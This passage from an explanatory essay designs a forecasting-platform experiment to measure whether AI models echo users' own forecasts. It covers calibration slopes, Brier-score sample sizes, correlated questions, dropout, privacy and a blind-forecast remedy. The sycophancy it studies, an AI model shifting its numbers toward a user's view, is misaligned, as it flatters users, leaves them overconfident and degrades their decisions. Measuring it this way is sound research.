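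Sycophancy doesn't always increase this outward movement. Suppose a user at 70% consults an assistant whose blind forecast is 90%. If the assistant shifts towards her forecast and says 85%, she will probably end up less extreme than if it had said 90%. The platform should therefore separate cases where the blind forecast is more extreme than the user's from those where it is less extreme or on the other side of 50%. It has both forecasts before it assigns anyone to a group, so the split doesn't undermine the random assignment.

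These tests need relatively few forecasts. If people's movements have a standard deviation of 10 points, about 390 independent forecasts per group would usually be enough to detect an average difference of 2 points. But movement isn't harmful in itself, since a timid forecaster who goes from 60% to 80% on good evidence has improved.

### Calibration slope

Once questions resolve, the platform can check whether people's confidence was justified. It can group forecasts into probability bands and measure the calibration error in each, but this works poorly with small samples because chance alone creates gaps between forecasts and outcomes. With 350 forecasts in ten bands, even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would typically show a calibration error of about 0.005. In Nechepurenko and Shuvalov's simulated contest of that size, the market's error was 0.008.

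The calibration slope uses all the forecasts together. It comes from a logistic regression, which fits the outcomes to this equation:

log(P / (1 − P)) = a + b × log(p / (1 − p))

Here p is the forecast and P is the fitted chance that the event happens. The logarithms are log-odds, which are zero at 50% and grow without limit as a probability approaches 100%. If the slope b is 1 and a is 0, events happen as often as the forecasts imply. If b is below 1, the forecasters are overconfident and their forecasts are too extreme, while a b above 1 means they are too cautious.

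The table shows how often events happen at different slopes when a is 0.

| Forecast | Slope of 1.3 | Slope of 1 | Slope of 0.7 | Slope of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 75% | 70% | 64% | 60% |
| 90% | 95% | 90% | 82% | 75% |
| 99% | 99.7% | 99% | 96% | 91% |

The other number, a, measures a general tendency to forecast too high or too low. For example, a forecaster who says 90% for events that happen 60% of the time, and 10% for events that happen 20% of the time, has a slope of 0.41, which means her forecasts are too extreme. Her a is −0.49, which means they are also too high on average. When she says 50%, the equation predicts that the event will happen 38% of the time.

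The platform would estimate a slope for each group. If the slope is 0.9 with the assistant that doesn't see the user's forecast and 0.7 with the one that does, the agreeable assistant has probably made its users more overconfident. Random errors can also lower the slope, because they spread forecasts out without adding information. Outward movement helps to distinguish exaggeration from random error, since exaggeration pushes people further in the direction they already favoured, while random errors push them both ways.

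Forecasts of 0% and 100% have infinite log-odds, so the platform could count them as 1% and 99%. It should choose those limits before looking at the results, because a few wrong forecasts at the extremes can change the slope a great deal.

### How many forecasts it would take

Brier scores vary a lot through luck. Someone who says 80%, and is right to, scores 0.04 when the event happens and 0.64 when it doesn't, which gives her scores a standard deviation of 0.24. A reasonable assumption for a platform is 0.25. To compare two groups, the number of independent forecasts needed in each is:

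n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (standard deviation)² / (difference)²

The 1.96 sets a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no difference, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real one. For a difference of 0.02, n is 2 × 7.85 × 0.0625 / 0.0004, or about 2,450, and it quadruples if the difference is halved.

| True difference in Brier score | Independent forecasts per group |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 390 |
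| 0.02 | 2,450 |
| 0.01 | 9,800 |
| 0.005 | 39,200 |

The harm could easily be smaller than 0.02. In the earlier example of a user who averages her own forecast with an accurate assistant's advice, an echo of 0.5 caused a harm of only 0.012. Detecting that would take about 6,800 forecasts per group.

The calibration slope is much more sensitive to overconfidence than the Brier score is. If everyone forecast either 20% or 80%, 2,450 independent forecasts per group would be enough to detect a drop in the slope from 1 to about 0.86. With a slope of 0.86, events forecast at 80% happen about 77% of the time, which adds only 0.001 to the Brier score. But the slope doesn't show whether people have lost useful information, so the platform needs the Brier score too.

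All these numbers hold only if the forecasts are independent, but forecasts on the same question aren't, because they share an outcome. In the earlier example with final forecasts of 82%, 72% and 79%, the woman whose assistant echoed her gets the best score if the event happens (0.03, against 0.08 and 0.04) and the worst if it doesn't (0.67, against 0.52 and 0.62). Recruiting more people to answer that question wouldn't help, just as it wouldn't have with the Nvidia forecasts.

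The formula for Ming's teams of three also applies here. A set of n forecasts is worth about n / (1 + (m − 1)r) independent ones, where m is the number of forecasts per question and r is the correlation between their squared errors. With 50 forecasts per question and a correlation of 0.5, 2,450 forecasts are worth about 96 independent ones. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's archive lists 200,901 forecasts but only 298 scored questions. With the same correlation, those forecasts would be worth no more than about 600 independent ones.

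Assigning people to different assistants within each question recovers much of this loss, because a surprising outcome hurts every group. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov show that when two forecasts of the same event differ by d, and the event's true chance is q, the difference between their Brier scores has a variance of:

4q(1 − q)d²

If an event has a 50% chance and two forecasts of it are 15 points apart, the standard deviation of the difference in their Brier scores is 0.15. Detecting an average difference of 0.02 then takes about 350 questions with a one-sided test, which looks for a change in one direction only, or about 440 with a two-sided test. The formula behind these estimates was derived to compare an AI forecaster with a market price. Two individuals could easily disagree by 30 points, which would quadruple the number of questions.

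With many people in each group, the relevant d is the gap between the groups' average forecasts. If that gap is typically 10 points, about 200 questions would be enough to detect a difference of 0.02, and about 800 to detect 0.01. Sycophancy leaves the average forecast much the same, so it should produce a smaller gap than shared bad advice does and require fewer questions. But the harm will also vary from one question to another, which limits how far the number of questions can fall.

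A large platform could do this. Metaculus's main bot tournament has three seasons a year, each with 300 to 500 questions, though enough people would also have to answer them. The analysis would still need to account for the same people answering many questions and for related outcomes, such as the price of oil in March and in April.

### What could go wrong

People can still drop out of the experiment even when random assignment keeps them from choosing their assistant. Someone assigned to no assistant might lose interest and skip the final forecast. If the people who leave are mostly weak forecasters, that group will look better than it should. The platform can count the initial forecast as final for anyone who doesn't come back, and keep everyone in the group it assigned them to.

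Many people will also have another chatbot open. If 40% of the group assigned no assistant secretly use one that is equally harmful, a true difference of 0.02 would appear as 0.012, and the number of forecasts needed per group would rise from about 2,450 to about 6,800. People in the other two groups might also consult an outside chatbot about their forecasts, which would make those groups more alike.

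Automatic detection of AI use is unlikely to help much. In July 2026, the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, stopped requiring authors to disclose their use of AI and began scanning all posts for AI writing. But scanning can't show where a forecast of 85% came from. A platform would do better to ask people after each question whether they had used another assistant, with no penalty for saying yes. It shouldn't drop people who say yes from the main comparison, since they may differ from the others in skill or effort. It could also make outside chatbots less tempting by offering a good assistant of its own and collecting the final forecast in the same sitting.

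Effects can also spread between groups. A forecaster whose assistant supported her view might post its arguments in the comments, where people without an assistant will read them. Hiding comments until the final forecast prevents this on the current question, but people may still carry habits over to the next one, such as distrust of the assistant. Giving each person the same kind of assistant for a whole season would avoid that, but the platform would then be comparing different people and would need many more of them.

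The chats raise privacy problems because people may mention their employer or reveal something confidential. Most of the analysis needs only the initial forecast, blind forecast, advice, final forecast and outcome, along with codes for the person, question, group and model version. The platform could extract these and delete the chats, but it could then no longer check whether a user had asked for one-sided support.

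The RAND x Metaculus Policy Challenge, a 2025 student contest, offers a partial precedent. Metaculus (2025) agreed to share participants' answers to an entry questionnaire with RAND, with names removed and public scores attached, but didn't share individual forecasts. Registration included a notice and a request for consent. Removing names may not keep participants anonymous, however, because anyone can look up a public score on the leaderboard. A study might also have to exclude minors or ask for their parents' consent, since Metaculus competitions are generally open to people from age 13 and the student contest had no minimum age.

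A forecaster who loses prize money because the platform gave her the worse assistant has a fair complaint. The platform could reassign everyone to an assistant on each question, which would spread the disadvantage roughly evenly over a season. Or it could run the study on questions without prizes, though people might then try less hard.

Finally, the assistant may change during the study, as GPT-4o did in April 2025. An update affects the groups at the same time, so the comparison between them stays fair, but the average can be misleading. If the echo is 0.1 in the first half of the study and 0.5 in the second, the overall figure of 0.3 describes neither version. The platform should use a fixed version if the developer offers one, and record the version and instructions behind every answer. It could also ask the assistant the same test questions every day, with and without a user's opinion,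 and analyse the data from before and after any sudden change separately.

### Using the blind forecast as a remedy

If people forecast better when the assistant can't see their number, the platform can give that version to everyone. Each forecaster would enter her own forecast first and then see one the assistant made without seeing hers. The platform could still use her initial forecast when it combines people's forecasts, and she would know that the assistant hadn't moved its number to please her.

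Metaculus already has some of what a platform would need to detect the effect, since its bots forecast without their owners' influence and explain their reasoning. But under the 2024 rules, the bots' comments became public only after a question closed, which is too late to help anyone forecasting on it. Showing a bot's comment earlier would be worthwhile if the bot is accurate, and Wilson's results suggest that a team of the best bots is about as accurate as Metaculus's professional forecasters.

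A blind forecast leaves out any information that only the user has. If she has spoken to two legislators who plan to change their votes, she could tell the assistant that without giving her own probability, and the platform could show the assistant's forecasts from before and after. If the forecast rises from 60% to 70%, she can ask whether the fact justifies a ten-point increase. Some risk remains, because the facts she chooses to mention may reveal which way she is leaning.

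Seeing the assistant's blind forecast may also encourage people to copy it, so the platform should combine people's initial forecasts and count the assistant's only once.

The platform could keep measuring the echo after adopting this remedy. Whenever the assistant changed, the platform could give the new version some users' forecasts in the background and compare its answers with its blind forecasts. Users would see only the blind forecasts.
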